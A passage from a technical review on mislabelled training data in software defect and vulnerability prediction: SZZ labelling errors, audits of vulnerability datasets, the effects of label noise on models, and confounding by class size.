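Or suppose B did introduce the bug, but C also rewords a help message in line 9, which A added. C is now a tangled commit, meaning it mixes unrelated changes. SZZ cannot identify which of the changed lines fixed the postage, so it traces both and marks A as well as B as bug-introducing.

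A third failure occurs when the original author forgot something. If the fix only adds a line, such as a check for negative weights, SZZ has no earlier line to trace and marks nothing.

### How often SZZ goes wrong

Herbold and colleagues tested SZZ on the same 38 Apache projects, starting with the links between commits and reports. For every 100 correct links in the median project, SZZ found 85 and added 12 false ones. Some projects did much worse, usually because of a local habit. In commons-collections, SZZ found only 19% of the links, because one of its tests depends on knowing which developer was responsible for a report, and the project often did not record this. In parquet-mr, SZZ added more than four false links for every true one, because developers cited proposed changes on GitHub by number and SZZ looked those numbers up in the project's bug tracker. In Nutch, a developer created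 a trial report, which became number 1. Under the standard rules, any commit by that developer with a "1" in its message could count as a fix for that report.

Reports filed under the wrong type add more errors. For every 100 commits that fixed a bug, SZZ found 87 but also included 81 that did not fix one, so nearly half of its "fixes" were mislabeled.

Herbold and colleagues had no verified answers for the second stage, so they compared SZZ with their own improved version, which starts from the hand-checked fixes and skips changes to spacing, comments, tests, examples and code organisation. For every 100 bug-introducing commits that the improved version found, ordinary SZZ found 92 of them and 93 others. When ordinary SZZ started from the hand-checked fixes, it added only 12 others, so most of its false results came from the fixes it normally starts with, especially those linked to reports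 labelled with the wrong type. An automatic version with all the improvements but no hand-checking still added 70.

These counts leave out any mistake that both versions make. Herbold and colleagues found 20 bugs whose cause the developers had named in a commit message, and their version identified the right commit for 16 of them. In the other four, a later change to the same line had hidden the true origin, as in the example of the changed spacing. Herbold and colleagues also cite a manual study by Rodríguez-Pérez and co-workers of 86 bugs in two other projects. In that study, SZZ found about 70% of the true origins, but only 24% of the commits it marked were right. The study counted only the first commit that contributed to a bug, which makes SZZ look somewhat worse than it is.

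To label files, a researcher also has to decide which release each bug belongs to. The usual method, used in the Eclipse data, assigns a bug to a release if it was discovered in the following six months. Herbold and colleagues could find no empirical basis for the six months. The window misses bugs that were in the release but took a year to surface, and it can include bugs introduced after the release. They instead assigned bugs to releases by the dates of the commits that introduced and fixed them. Measured against those assignments, SZZ with a six-month window found a third of the defective files in the median release, and for each file it correctly marked as defective, it wrongly marked about one clean file. On the 20 bugs with known causes, assignment by commit date was right every time and the six-month window was right for 12.

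Bug trackers have a field for the versions that a bug affects, but Herbold and colleagues found it filled in for 11 of 20 bugs and completely correct for one. People tend to enter only the version they are using. In one report, the author listed a single version in the field but wrote in the description that the bug surely affected all versions.

### Tangled commits

Several teams have measured how much of a bug-fixing commit fixes the bug. Mills and co-workers, cited by Herbold and colleagues, checked the file changes in such commits by hand and found that about 64% were not part of the repair. Nearly half of these unrelated changes only added code, which SZZ ignores, and most of the rest were changes to tests, reorganised code and comments. Herbold and colleagues estimate that about 34% of the files in bug-fixing commits would still get a false "defective" label.

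Herbold (2022) had four people label each changed line in bug-fixing commits and accepted a label if at least three agreed. Between 17% and 32% of the changes in these commits altered the source code to fix the problem. In production code, the part that runs when people use the program, the share was 66% to 87%. Excluding tests and documentation therefore removes most of the irrelevant changes, but 13% to 34% of the changes in the remaining code are still unrelated to the bug.

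Researchers have improved SZZ since 2005. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (Petrulio, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) describes AG-SZZ, a version that ignores formatting, comments and blank lines, and can follow a line after someone renames the function around it. Two other versions select one commit from AG-SZZ's results as the source of the bug, either the largest or the most recent. In the postage example, a version that skips formatting would pass over B and correctly mark A. None of these versions can exclude an irrelevant line in a tangled commit if the commit changed more than the line's formatting or comments. Petrulio and colleagues regard the second stage as an open problem.

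Better reference labels may help more than further rules. Petrulio and colleagues worked with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to add a field to its bug tracker for recording which change caused a bug. After 22 months, the field had produced hand-validated links between 5,348 groups of commits. The people who fill it in know the code, whereas Herbold and colleagues were often unsure of their own judgements because they did not know the projects well enough.

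However, the older labels are still in use. Herbold and colleagues listed 15 public data sets for defect prediction, and Petrulio and colleagues counted 8 of them that used the original SZZ.

### Vulnerability labels

Security data sets rely on many of the same steps. In 2023, Croft and colleagues audited four data sets of C and C++ functions, each with a different source of labels. Devign's creators searched for security fixes by keyword and then checked the commits by hand. D2A's labels come from a static analysis tool, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. A function counts as "vulnerable" if the tool's warning disappears after a fix. Juliet consists of artificial examples.

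| Data set | Functions | Labelled vulnerable | "Vulnerable" labels that were wrong | Near-duplicates | Identical code with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 188,636 | 5.8% | 46% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Devign | 27,318 | 45.6% | 20% | 10% | 0.9% |
| D2A | 1,295,623 | 1.4% | 71% | 98% | 47% |
| Juliet | 253,002 | 36.8% | 0% | 84% | 25% |

Two of the researchers independently examined 70 "vulnerable" functions from each set to find wrong labels. For each function, they read the fix and the description of the flaw, then judged whether the change to the function was related to the flaw. Their agreement was 0.627 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved disagreements by discussion and counted unclear labels as correct. With 70 functions per set, each percentage could be off by about ten points in either direction.

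The wrong labels had three causes, which occurred in different proportions:

| Cause | Big-Vul | Devign | D2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change, such as new formatting, in a real security fix | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Cleanup change that supports the fix but is not where the flaw was | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Commit was not a fix for the flaw at all | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong labels among 70 | 32 | 14 | 50 |

In Big-Vul, many of the wrongly identified fixes came from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Chromium supplies 36% of the set's vulnerable functions, but its developers do not work on GitHub, and the links from the vulnerability database led to the wrong commits. In D2A, the script relied on ordinary words in commit messages, so it wrongly treated a commit that mentioned "memory" as a repair of unsafe memory use. More than 97% of the tool's warnings were also of the type it rates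 least reliable. Devign did best because its creators had read the commits, but they apparently did not check whether each changed function was part of the fix.

Croft and colleagues checked whether a function was relevant to the reported flaw, but not whether an attacker could use it. Zhang and Chen ran a stricter test in 2026, using attacks meant to trigger the flaw.

#### Effects on a trained model

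To see what these problems do, Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, a neural network that had outperformed earlier vulnerability detectors, on each data set.

They first tested it on the hand-checked functions. With the corrected labels, precision was 29% lower for Devign, 50% lower for Big-Vul and 80% lower for D2A. These drops are close to the shares of wrong labels, as expected. Every function in the sample was originally labelled "vulnerable", so any function the model flagged counted as a success, even if its label was wrong. The model evidently flagged the mislabelled functions at least as readily as the truly vulnerable ones. The experiment does not show how a model would perform after training on correct labels, because the training labels were not changed.

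The other two problems concern repeated code. The researchers counted functions as duplicates if they had nearly the same code and the same label. Duplicates arise naturally, since a project keeps many versions of a function and programmers copy and rename code. D2A also lists a function again for each line that the tool flags, and two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, have a common origin and share much of their code. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can label the test copy correctly by memorizing the training copy.

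Contradictions are identical pieces of code with opposite labels, and they have a different cause in each data set. In Big-Vul, a function counts as safe until someone discovers its flaw, and the same code then enters the data again as vulnerable. In Devign, developers applied a fix to several branches (parallel copies of the project), but the script recognised it in only one. In D2A, the tool gave the same warning on many commits, but only some of them changed the flagged line.

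The scores below are MCC, on which guessing earns about 0.

| Data set | Duplicates kept | Duplicates of training code removed from test | Contradictions kept | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.833 |
| Devign | 0.284 | 0.244 | 0.285 | 0.289 |
| D2A | 0.774 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.748 |
| Juliet | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.910 | 0.999 |

With the contradictions in place, the model trained on D2A never identified a vulnerable function. For code with both labels, it chose the more common one, "non-vulnerable". With the contradictions removed, the model scored 0.748, but most of that score comes from duplicates. When Croft and colleagues then removed the duplicates as well, recall fell from 63% to 5%. D2A has 1.3 million entries but very little variety.

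Big-Vul's scores are stable, but a score of 0.83 shows only that the model reproduces the dataset's labels well, and nearly half of the "vulnerable" labels are wrong. Croft and colleagues also suspect that the dataset's few contradictions are only part of a larger problem, because a function with an undiscovered flaw causes no contradiction until somebody reports the flaw. In earlier work, they found at least twice as many of these hidden vulnerabilities as known ones.

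The researchers also found little harm from incomplete entries or older training data. Big-Vul has 33,246 incomplete functions, mostly because the extraction script started at the line with the function's name and missed the line before it. D2A has 10,824 entries with no code at all. Training without incomplete entries raised the scores slightly, but the differences were not statistically significant. Performance also did not decline significantly when the researchers trained on the oldest code and tested on progressively newer code.

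Croft and colleagues used one model and tested each problem while the others were still present, so the effects could be larger or smaller with a different model or a cleaner data set.

### Labels on the wrong unit

Sometimes a label is wrong because nobody could give a correct one. For example, suppose a short function copies data into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length. One part of the program calls it only after checking that the data fit, while another passes it whatever an attacker sends. The program has a flaw, but whether the function itself is "vulnerable" depends on which code calls it, and the fix could go in either the function or the unsafe caller.

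Juliet contains many such functions. Its makers wrote it to test whether security tools can follow data from one function to another, so its examples use helper functions that lack safety checks and are dangerous only when they receive certain values. Copies of the same helper appear in both the vulnerable and the safe examples, which produces the 25% of contradictory entries. Each program in Juliet is labeled correctly, but errors arise when a researcher splits it into functions and gives each one the program's label. The raters had the same difficulty with real code, where they could not always decide whether the caller of a vulnerable function was vulnerable too. They counted these cases, like other unclear ones, as correct.

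Defect data have a similar problem, because SZZ marks single commits as the source of a bug, though the bug may come from how several commits work together. Developers often spread a feature over several commits, and the Mozilla links cover groups of four or five commits on average. Petrulio and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said they would rather know which feature introduced a defect than which commit did.

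### Random slips and systematic errors

Random errors are equally likely to affect any record, but systematic errors affect some kinds of record more than others and so create false patterns. Suppose a project has 1,000 files by veterans and 1,000 by newcomers, and 200 in each group are defective. If developers forget to record 30% of the links at random, the data will contain 140 defective files in each group. Both counts are too low, but the comparison is still fair. If veterans forget 10% and newcomers 50%, the data will contain 180 defective files for veterans and 100 for newcomers. A model trained on these labels will predict more defects in veterans' files, and it will seem accurate because the test labels have the same gaps.

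Typing mistakes and wrong calculations are mostly slips, as was the mistyped report number in the Eclipse commit. Most of the other causes are systematic. Improvements are mislabelled as bugs far more often than the reverse. Whether a link is missing depends on the severity of the bug and the experience of the developer. The original SZZ blames the last commit to change a line, so a large reformatting commit can be blamed for many old bugs. The Chromium errors affect one project, and those in D2A come from one tool. The missing first lines in Big-Vul are also systematic, but they made no measurable difference to the model.

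With more data, a model can average out many random errors, but collecting more data in the same way repeats a systematic error, so researchers need to know which kind they have. Bird and colleagues checked this for missing links between bug reports and commits by comparing the linked bugs with all the fixed bugs in the database. The same comparison works for any property that the bug reports record. It does not work for properties of the commits, such as their size, because a researcher would first have to find every bug-fixing commit, including the unlinked ones, which Bird and colleagues considered possible only through extensive manual work.

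## How much do wrong labels harm a model?

The harm depends on the number of wrong labels, their direction, and whether they follow a pattern. For a model with unlimited training data, a short calculation gives the effect of the number and direction of the errors. Real models have limited data, and in experiments on software projects they sometimes do better or worse than the calculation predicts.

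### How wrong labels move the cut-off

Let η(x) be the true chance that a file with features x is defective. If 70 of every 100 files with the same measurements are defective, η(x) is 0.7. Let ρ1 be the share of defective files labeled "clean", and ρ0 the share of clean files labeled "defective".

A file can get the label "defective" in two ways. It may be defective and keep its correct label, which has a chance of η(x)(1 − ρ1), or it may be clean and get a wrong label, which has a chance of (1 − η(x))ρ0. Adding the two gives the chance that the records call it defective:

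observed chance = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η(x)

A model sees only the labels, so with enough data it learns the observed chance. Most models then flag a file if that chance is above 50%. Setting the observed chance to 0.5 and solving for η(x) gives the true chance at which flagging starts:

true cut-off = (0.5 − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

| Defective files labelled clean (ρ1) | Clean files labelled defective (ρ0) | True cut-off |
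|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0% | 20% | 37.5% |

If 20% of defective files are labelled clean and 20% of clean files are labelled defective, the errors cancel and the model flags the same files as it would with correct labels. If developers fail to record 40% of the defects and make no other errors, a file with a 70% chance of being defective has only a 0.6 × 70% = 42% chance of being labelled defective. A model with a 50% cut-off then classifies it as clean, along with every other file whose true chance is below 83%, so recall falls. If the only errors are clean files labelled defective, the model flags files with a true chance below 50%, including more clean ones.

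As long as ρ0 and ρ1 add up to less than 1, the observed chance rises with the true chance, so the ranking of files doesn't change. A team that inspects the ten riskiest files would pick the same ten. A team that knows the error rates can also correct the cut-off. With ρ1 at 40% and ρ0 at zero, it should flag every file with an observed chance above 30%. Kim and colleagues advise estimating the rates by checking a sample of the labels by hand before using the data.

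### Errors that depend on the file

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys the standard models of label errors. They differ in what the chance of an error depends on:

- **Random noise:** every label has the same chance of being wrong. A mistyped report number comes close to this.
- **Class-dependent noise:** the chance depends on the true label. Wrong report types are an example, since improvements end up labelled as bugs far more often than the reverse.
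- **Instance-dependent noise:** the chance depends on the item itself, as when developers link serious bugs to their fixes less often than minor ones.

The formula covers random and class-dependent noise, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, every file has the same observed chance and the labels carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the files with the highest true chance have the lowest observed chance. Diochnos points out that one rate can exceed one half if the other is low enough.

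With instance-dependent noise, the cut-off differs between groups of files. Suppose again that veterans forget to record 10% of their bug fixes and newcomers 50%. By the formula, the true cut-off is 56% for veterans' files and 100% for newcomers', so the model flags a newcomer's file only if it is certain to be defective. The model can also rank files in the wrong order. A veteran's file with a 40% true chance of being defective has an observed chance of 36%, while a newcomer's file with a 60% true chance has an observed chance of 30%, so the veteran's file looks riskier although it is safer. These errors occur only if the features let the model distinguish the two groups, but defect data often include measures of experience.

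Instance-dependent errors do no lasting harm if the features fully determine the correct label and every item's error rate is below one half. Most labels on each kind of item are then still right, so a model with enough data can learn the correct label for each kind. Defect prediction does not meet the first condition, because files with the same measurements often differ in whether they have a bug.

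A given number of wrong labels does the most damage when they are concentrated in one part of the data. Suppose one part of a program contains 20% of its files, and slightly more than half the labels there are wrong. About 10% of all labels are then wrong, but a model that learns the majority label gives wrong answers for that whole part, or 20% of the files. With enough data, the same number of errors spread at random would leave the best rule unchanged. Diochnos uses a similar construction to show what a deliberate attacker could do to training data.

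### What random errors cost

Random label errors make it harder to tell a good rule from a bad one. If r is the share of labels that are wrong, the measured gap between two rules' error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2r, so at 20% noise a gap of five percentage points looks like three. The amount of data needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r)², which is about 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%. The basic result comes from a 1988 analysis by Angluin and Laird, which Diochnos sets out.

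The same reasoning applies to wrong labels in the test set. A model disagrees with a test label if the model is wrong and the label right, or the model right and the label wrong. With two possible labels, this gives:

measured error = r + (1 − 2r) × true error

If a model is right 95% of the time and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured error is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14%, so it scores 86%. A perfect model scores 90% on the same test. The perfect model still scores higher, but the wrong labels shrink the gap from five points to four.

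That ordering may not hold if the test errors follow a pattern. Suppose the 10% of wrong labels all come from one faulty script, and a model learned to reproduce the script's errors from training data with the same fault. That model gives the same wrong answers on those items and scores 100%, while a perfect model scores 90%, so a researcher comparing their scores would choose the worse model.

### Flipping labels on purpose

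In *Dealing with Noise in Defect Prediction* (2011), Kim and colleagues measured the harm from wrong labels by adding errors to data they regarded as nearly clean. For example, developers had linked 92% of the recorded bugs to their fixes in SWT, Eclipse's toolkit for windows and buttons, and 96% in Debug, another part of Eclipse. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation and flipped labels at random only in the training folds, so the test labels were unchanged.

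Some of the data sets describe changes and others describe files. The model was a Bayesian network, which estimates the chance of each label from the features. The table gives its F1 on the defective examples.

| Data set | Defective examples | Some defective examples relabelled clean | Some clean examples relabelled defective | Both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columba (changes) | 530 of 1,800 | Down 0.05 at 60% | Little change | Down 0.10–0.15 at 60% |
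| Scarab (changes) | 366 of 1,090 | Down less than 0.05 at 60% | Little change | Down 0.10–0.15 at 60% |
| Eclipse (changes) | 67 of 659 | From 0.62 to 0.55 at 40% | From 0.6 to 0.4 at 20% | No better than a coin toss from 40% |
| SWT (files) | 653 of 1,485 | From 0.79 to about 0.78 at 60% | About 0.78 at 60% | Falls quickly from 40% |
| Debug (files) | 263 of 1,065 | Stable up to 50% | Stable up to 50% | Falls above 20% |

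Kim and colleagues concluded that mislabeling only clean code as defective, or only defective code as clean, does little harm if there are enough defective examples. They also concluded that performance drops significantly once 20% to 35% of the labels are wrong and both kinds of error are present.

The percentages in the one-sided columns are shares of one class, while those in the last column are shares of the whole training set. Relabelling 60% of Columba's buggy changes, for example, alters about 18% of all its labels. One-sided errors also shrink the observed difference between defective and clean files less than two-sided errors do. With 30% errors in one direction, 70% of the difference remains, compared with 40% when there are 30% errors in both directions.

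Errors in one direction should still have hurt more than they did. If 60% of the defective files are labelled "clean", no file's chance of being labelled defective can exceed 40%, so a model that learned these chances exactly would flag nothing at a 50% cut-off. Yet the score on SWT hardly changed. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model can still learn what defective files look like from the remaining defective examples. The type of model may also matter, because simple Bayesian models tend to count related features as separate evidence. This pushes their estimates towards 0 or 1, so shifting the cut-off changes few answers.

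Random errors in both directions do not move the cut-off, but they did the most harm, probably because the data sets are small. At 35% noise, the factor of 1/(1 − 2r)² is about 11, so the roughly 960 training files in Debug are about as useful as 86 correctly labelled ones. Relabelling 20% of Eclipse's clean changes as buggy adds about 118 false labels to only 67 correct ones, so nearly two-thirds of the "buggy" labels are then wrong. Rahman and co-workers, whom Tantithamthavorn and colleagues cite in a study described below, also found that the size of a defect data set mattered more than the bias they had injected.

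F1 can make the damage look smaller than it is. Columba's F1 started between 0.50 and 0.55, and guessing by coin toss scores about 0.37 on the same data, so a loss of 0.10 to 0.15 removes most of the model's advantage over guessing.

Kim and colleagues also compared four types of model on SWT, with label errors in both directions. "Bagging" here means training several neural networks on different random samples and combining their predictions by vote.

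| Type of model | F1 with 15% of labels wrong | With 30% wrong | With 45% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Bayesian network | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Support vector machine | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Random guessing scores about 0.47 on SWT. Naive Bayes is stable, but its scores are poor throughout. The support vector machine is the most fragile, though not on every kind of data. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a study of malware classification, a support vector machine and a plain neural network both withstood flipped labels well. Two networks designed for images started with good scores, which fell quickly as label errors increased.

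Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may follow patterns that randomly flipping labels does not reproduce. They give the example of a badly managed team whose files are more likely to have wrong labels.

### Real errors in bug reports

To study how real labelling errors affect a model, researchers need data with both the original and the corrected labels. *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction* (Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) used reports that Herzig and colleagues had reclassified by hand. It kept 3,931 reports from Jackrabbit and the search library Lucene, two projects with good links between reports and code.

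They first tested whether the errors were random by training a model to predict which reports had the wrong type. The errors were partly predictable. For reports wrongly labelled as defects, the model reached an F1 of 0.70 in Jackrabbit and 0.73 in Lucene, compared with 0.19 for guessing. The best predictor was how often the person who filed the report had mislabelled earlier reports.

They run mostly in one direction:

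| Project | "Defect" reports | Share wrong | Other reports | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackrabbit | 966 | 24% | 922 | 2% |
| Lucene | 838 | 29% | 1,205 | 1% |

These shares are calculated from the recorded labels, but the formula uses shares of the true classes. Converting them shows that 17% to 20% of the reports that were not about defects were labeled "defect", and about 2% of the real defect reports were labeled as something else.

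Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then trained random forests to predict defective files in 22 releases, using corrected labels, labels with the real errors, or labels with the same number of errors placed at random. They repeated this 1,000 times per release on different random samples and tested every model against the corrected labels.

When the training data contained real errors in which reports were wrongly labeled as defects, median precision was the same as with corrected labels. Recall was much lower, at 68% of the clean level in Jackrabbit and 56% in Lucene. The rarer error of labeling a defect as something else had little effect. The researchers conclude that teams can trust the files flagged by a model trained on mislabeled data as much as those flagged by a model trained on clean data, but that it will miss more defective files.

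This result differs from what the simple formula predicts. In the formula, mislabelling clean files as defective lowers the cut-off. If 20% of clean files are labelled defective and 2% of defective files are labelled clean, the cut-off falls to about 38%, so the model should flag more files, with higher recall and lower precision. The experiment found unchanged precision and lower recall.

Two details of the experiment make the predicted effect smaller but don't reverse it. First, the rates above are for reports, while the model predicts files, and a file loses its "defective" label only if every defect report linked to it is wrong. Second, at most 7% of the files in any release were defective, so few clean files can have had a false label.

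The researchers also rebalanced the training data by removing some clean files and repeating some defective ones. If this makes the two labels equally common, the model flags a file when its observed chance exceeds the overall share of "defective" labels. That share follows the same formula, with the true share of defective files, π, in place of η(x):

ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η(x) > ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)π

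The noise terms cancel, leaving η(x) > π. With balanced labels and unlimited data, class-dependent errors should therefore change neither precision nor recall.

Something outside the formula must explain the loss of recall. Few files are defective, so each false label may considerably distort what the model learns about them. The errors also depend on who filed the report, which the formula does not account for. But recall under random errors was only 84% to 90% of its level under real errors, so the pattern in the real errors does not seem to have been the main problem. Random errors may do more harm because they affect more files, while several mislabelled reports often concern the same files. The study does not test these explanations, and it covers two projects and one type of model.

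The errors also affected which features seemed to cause defects. Between 80% and 85% of the most influential features, such as developers' experience, stayed at the top when the labels had real errors. Second- and third-ranked features were much less stable, and in one case only 18% kept their rank. A manager using such a model to decide which working practices to change could rely on its strongest finding but not on the rest.

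### Errors from SZZ

In predicting defective changes, most label errors come from SZZ. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction*, compared the original algorithm and three later versions, AG-SZZ, MA-SZZ and RA-SZZ, on 126,526 changes from ten Apache projects. MA-SZZ builds on AG-SZZ by also ignoring changes that only copy or merge code between branches. RA-SZZ ignores those changes and also refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does.

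Fan and colleagues trained models on the labels from each version and tested them all on the labels from RA-SZZ, which they considered the cleanest. Against those labels, 25% to 44% of the original algorithm's "buggy" labels were false. The original also missed 12% to 20% of the buggy changes, and AG-SZZ missed 30% on average.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen buggy change above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. On average, models trained on labels from the original SZZ or MA-SZZ scored 99% to 100% of the AUC of models trained on RA-SZZ labels. AG-SZZ labels caused statistically significant losses, which averaged 1% to 5% depending on the measure and the type of model.

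The formula also predicts that AG-SZZ would be worse. With the average error rates across the ten projects, the true cut-off is about 56% for the original SZZ and 69% for AG-SZZ. But AUC depends only on the ranking, and errors that depend only on the class don't change the ranking if there is enough data. The loss in AUC must therefore come from limited data or from errors that depend on the individual change.

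The original SZZ did make such errors, which can leave a model's AUC unchanged and still create more work for its users. It tended to label large clean changes as buggy and small buggy changes as clean, so models trained on its labels learned to flag large changes. Developers who followed these models would have read 9% to 10% more lines of code in false alarms than with the RA-SZZ models, or about 32,000 to 42,000 extra lines per project.

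These small losses do not show that SZZ's errors are harmless overall, because Fan and colleagues' experiment measures only the differences between the four versions. All four find bug fixes in the same way, and Herbold and colleagues traced most of SZZ's false results to that step, so these errors are in both the training and test labels. In *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), Herbold and colleagues also expect label errors to do less harm when a model predicts changes than when it predicts the defective files in a release, because change labels do not depend on the six-month window.

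### Do errors average out?

Random label errors matter little if there are enough examples and fewer than half of the labels are wrong, because the errors average out. Kim's experiment shows that defect data sets are often too small for that averaging to work, and many real errors are not random.

Some researchers similarly argue that deep neural networks can tolerate wrong labels, often citing Rolnick and co-workers. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper on telescope images, cites them for this claim but also warns that errors can bias the model's decisions. Researchers disagree partly because they examine models at different points in training. According to *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), a mathematical analysis of a small image network, training has two stages. The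 network first learns the pattern that the correctly labelled examples share and does well on new cases. Later, it memorises the wrongly labelled examples and its predictions get worse. Stopping training early can therefore prevent much of the damage.

Large amounts of noise also change how a network represents its examples. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on randomly mislabelled pictures and measured how strongly the wrong labels pulled the pictures towards the wrong classes. As the noise rose from 20% to 80%, this pull increased from 1.57 to 2.05 in the first group of layers and from 1.83 to 3.83 in the last.

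These studies of networks mostly use random errors, which have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising them one at a time. Errors with a common cause can follow a pattern. If a script wrongly marks every renamed function in a security fix as vulnerable, the network can learn that rule in the first stage along with the correct ones, and stopping training early will not prevent it.

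#### Neural defect predictors

There is little evidence yet on how wrong labels affect defect prediction. Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) have published a study plan, *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues*, but no results so far. They point out that two data sets can give similarly poor scores for different reasons, for example because defective files are rare in one and resemble clean files in the other. A team therefore cannot tell from a final score whether to rebalance its data or correct its labels.

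One planned study will train a small network with three hidden layers on about 40 to 50 data sets, altered so that defective files are rarer, the two classes are harder to separate, or both. On each of 100 passes through the data, it will record the training and validation errors, the network's weights, and the sizes of the adjustments to them, to see whether each problem produces a distinct pattern.

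The two problems are hard to separate, because removing defective files also changes which files are neighbours. The researchers will therefore measure both after every alteration and flag cases where the one they meant to hold steady has changed too much. To make the classes overlap, they will shift some files' features most of the way towards those of a file in the opposite class and keep the original labels. They acknowledge that this can create a mismatch between features and label, which is similar to the effect of a wrong label. But the study will not vary label noise itself, so it will not directly show how neural defect predictors react to wrong labels.

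#### Neural vulnerability detectors

Wrong labels are a more pressing concern in vulnerability detection. Croft and colleagues found them on 20% to 71% of the "vulnerable" functions in three widely used data sets, and precision fell when they corrected the test labels. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, found more wrong labels in Big-Vul. One function is labelled as a resource-management flaw although the commit only renamed some methods, and nine entries are labelled vulnerable although their code never changed. They also cite Nie and co-workers, who found that several detection methods got significantly worse after they added noise to the data.

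Cheng and colleagues tried to limit the damage by controlling the order in which a network sees its examples. Before each pass through the data, their method gives every function a difficulty score, which is close to 0 when the model confidently predicts the recorded label and close to 1 when it confidently predicts the opposite. The model trains only on functions that score below a threshold, which the method adjusts to let in harder ones gradually. Wrongly labelled functions should look difficult and so have little influence early in training. Compared with ordinary training, F1 rose by 2.4 points on Big-Vul, 3.6 on Devign and 2.0 on ReVeal, a third collection.

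These gains are measured against the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. On Big-Vul, the full method reached a precision of 96.1% and an F1 of 89.2%, which implies a recall of about 83%. In Croft's sample, 46% of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" labels were wrong. If that share holds throughout the dataset, a model that flagged only the truly vulnerable functions could have a recall of at most 54%. To reach 83%, the model must also have flagged more than six in ten of the mislabelled functions. Even if only 35% of these labels were wrong, which is near the low end of the sample's margin of error, it must have flagged about half of the mislabelled functions.

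If a model reproduces wrong labels on test functions, either the errors are not random and the model has learned to recognise something the mislabelled functions have in common, or the training data contain many copies of the test functions. Training on easy examples first does little to stop a model from learning a shared pattern, because a mislabelled function that resembles many others with the same wrong label gets a low difficulty score.

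## What is confounding, and why can correct data still mislead a model?

A model can be wrong even when every value in its training data is correct. One reason is confounding, a misleading link that a third factor creates between a feature and the outcome. Cleaning the data does not remove this link because the values are already correct.

### A worked example

Suppose a project has 200 classes, which are units of code that group data with the operations on them. Defects occur in 10% of the 100 small classes and 40% of the 100 large ones. Some classes are highly coupled, meaning they have many links to other classes. Large classes contain more code that can refer to other parts of the program, so 80 of them are highly coupled, compared with 20 of the small ones.

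| Size | Highly coupled classes | Defective | Other classes | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Large | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

Among classes of the same size, coupling makes no difference to the risk of a defect. Highly coupled classes have more defects overall only because 80% of them are large, so someone who looks only at the bottom row will wrongly conclude that high coupling doubles the risk.

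Checks for errors or outliers would find no problem here, because every label and measurement is correct and no value is extreme. As with systematic errors, collecting more data in the same way would not help.

To remove the effect of size, a researcher can compare classes within each size and then average the results, weighted by how common each size is. For highly coupled classes, this gives:

adjusted rate = (share of small classes × their defect rate) + (share of large classes × their defect rate) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

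The same calculation for the other classes also gives 25%, so the 18-point gap disappears. The method depends on the 20 small classes with high coupling and the 20 large classes without it. If every large class were highly coupled and no small one were, classes of the same size would not differ in coupling, and no calculation could separate the effect of size from the effect of coupling.

### The debate about class size

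In the 1990s, researchers proposed many measures of class design and tested whether they predicted faults, mostly one measure at a time. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, pointed out that almost none of these tests accounted for class size, although both the measures and the number of faults tended to rise with it.

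They checked this on 174 classes from a telecommunications framework written in C++. Users had reported failures caused by 192 faults, which were in 70 of the classes. For each design measure, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a chance between 0 and 1:

chance of a fault = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × measure + b₂ × lines of code))

They fitted the formula once without its last term, lines of code, and once with it. When lines of code are left out, b₁ also includes any effect of size that is correlated with the measure. Adding them makes b₁ describe the link between the measure and the outcome among classes of equal length.

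The table shows the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a measure rises by one standard deviation. The odds are the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault, and a factor of 1 means there is no link between the measure and faults.

| Design measure | Correlation with lines of code | Change in odds, size ignored | Change in odds, size included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total complexity of the methods (operations) in the class | 0.88 | × 1.74 | × 0.80 |
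| Number of methods the class can trigger | 0.88 | × 1.84 | × 0.73 |
| Number of methods added to those it inherits | 0.86 | × 1.98 | × 0.97 |
| Coupling to other classes | 0.46 | × 1.39 | × 1.02 |
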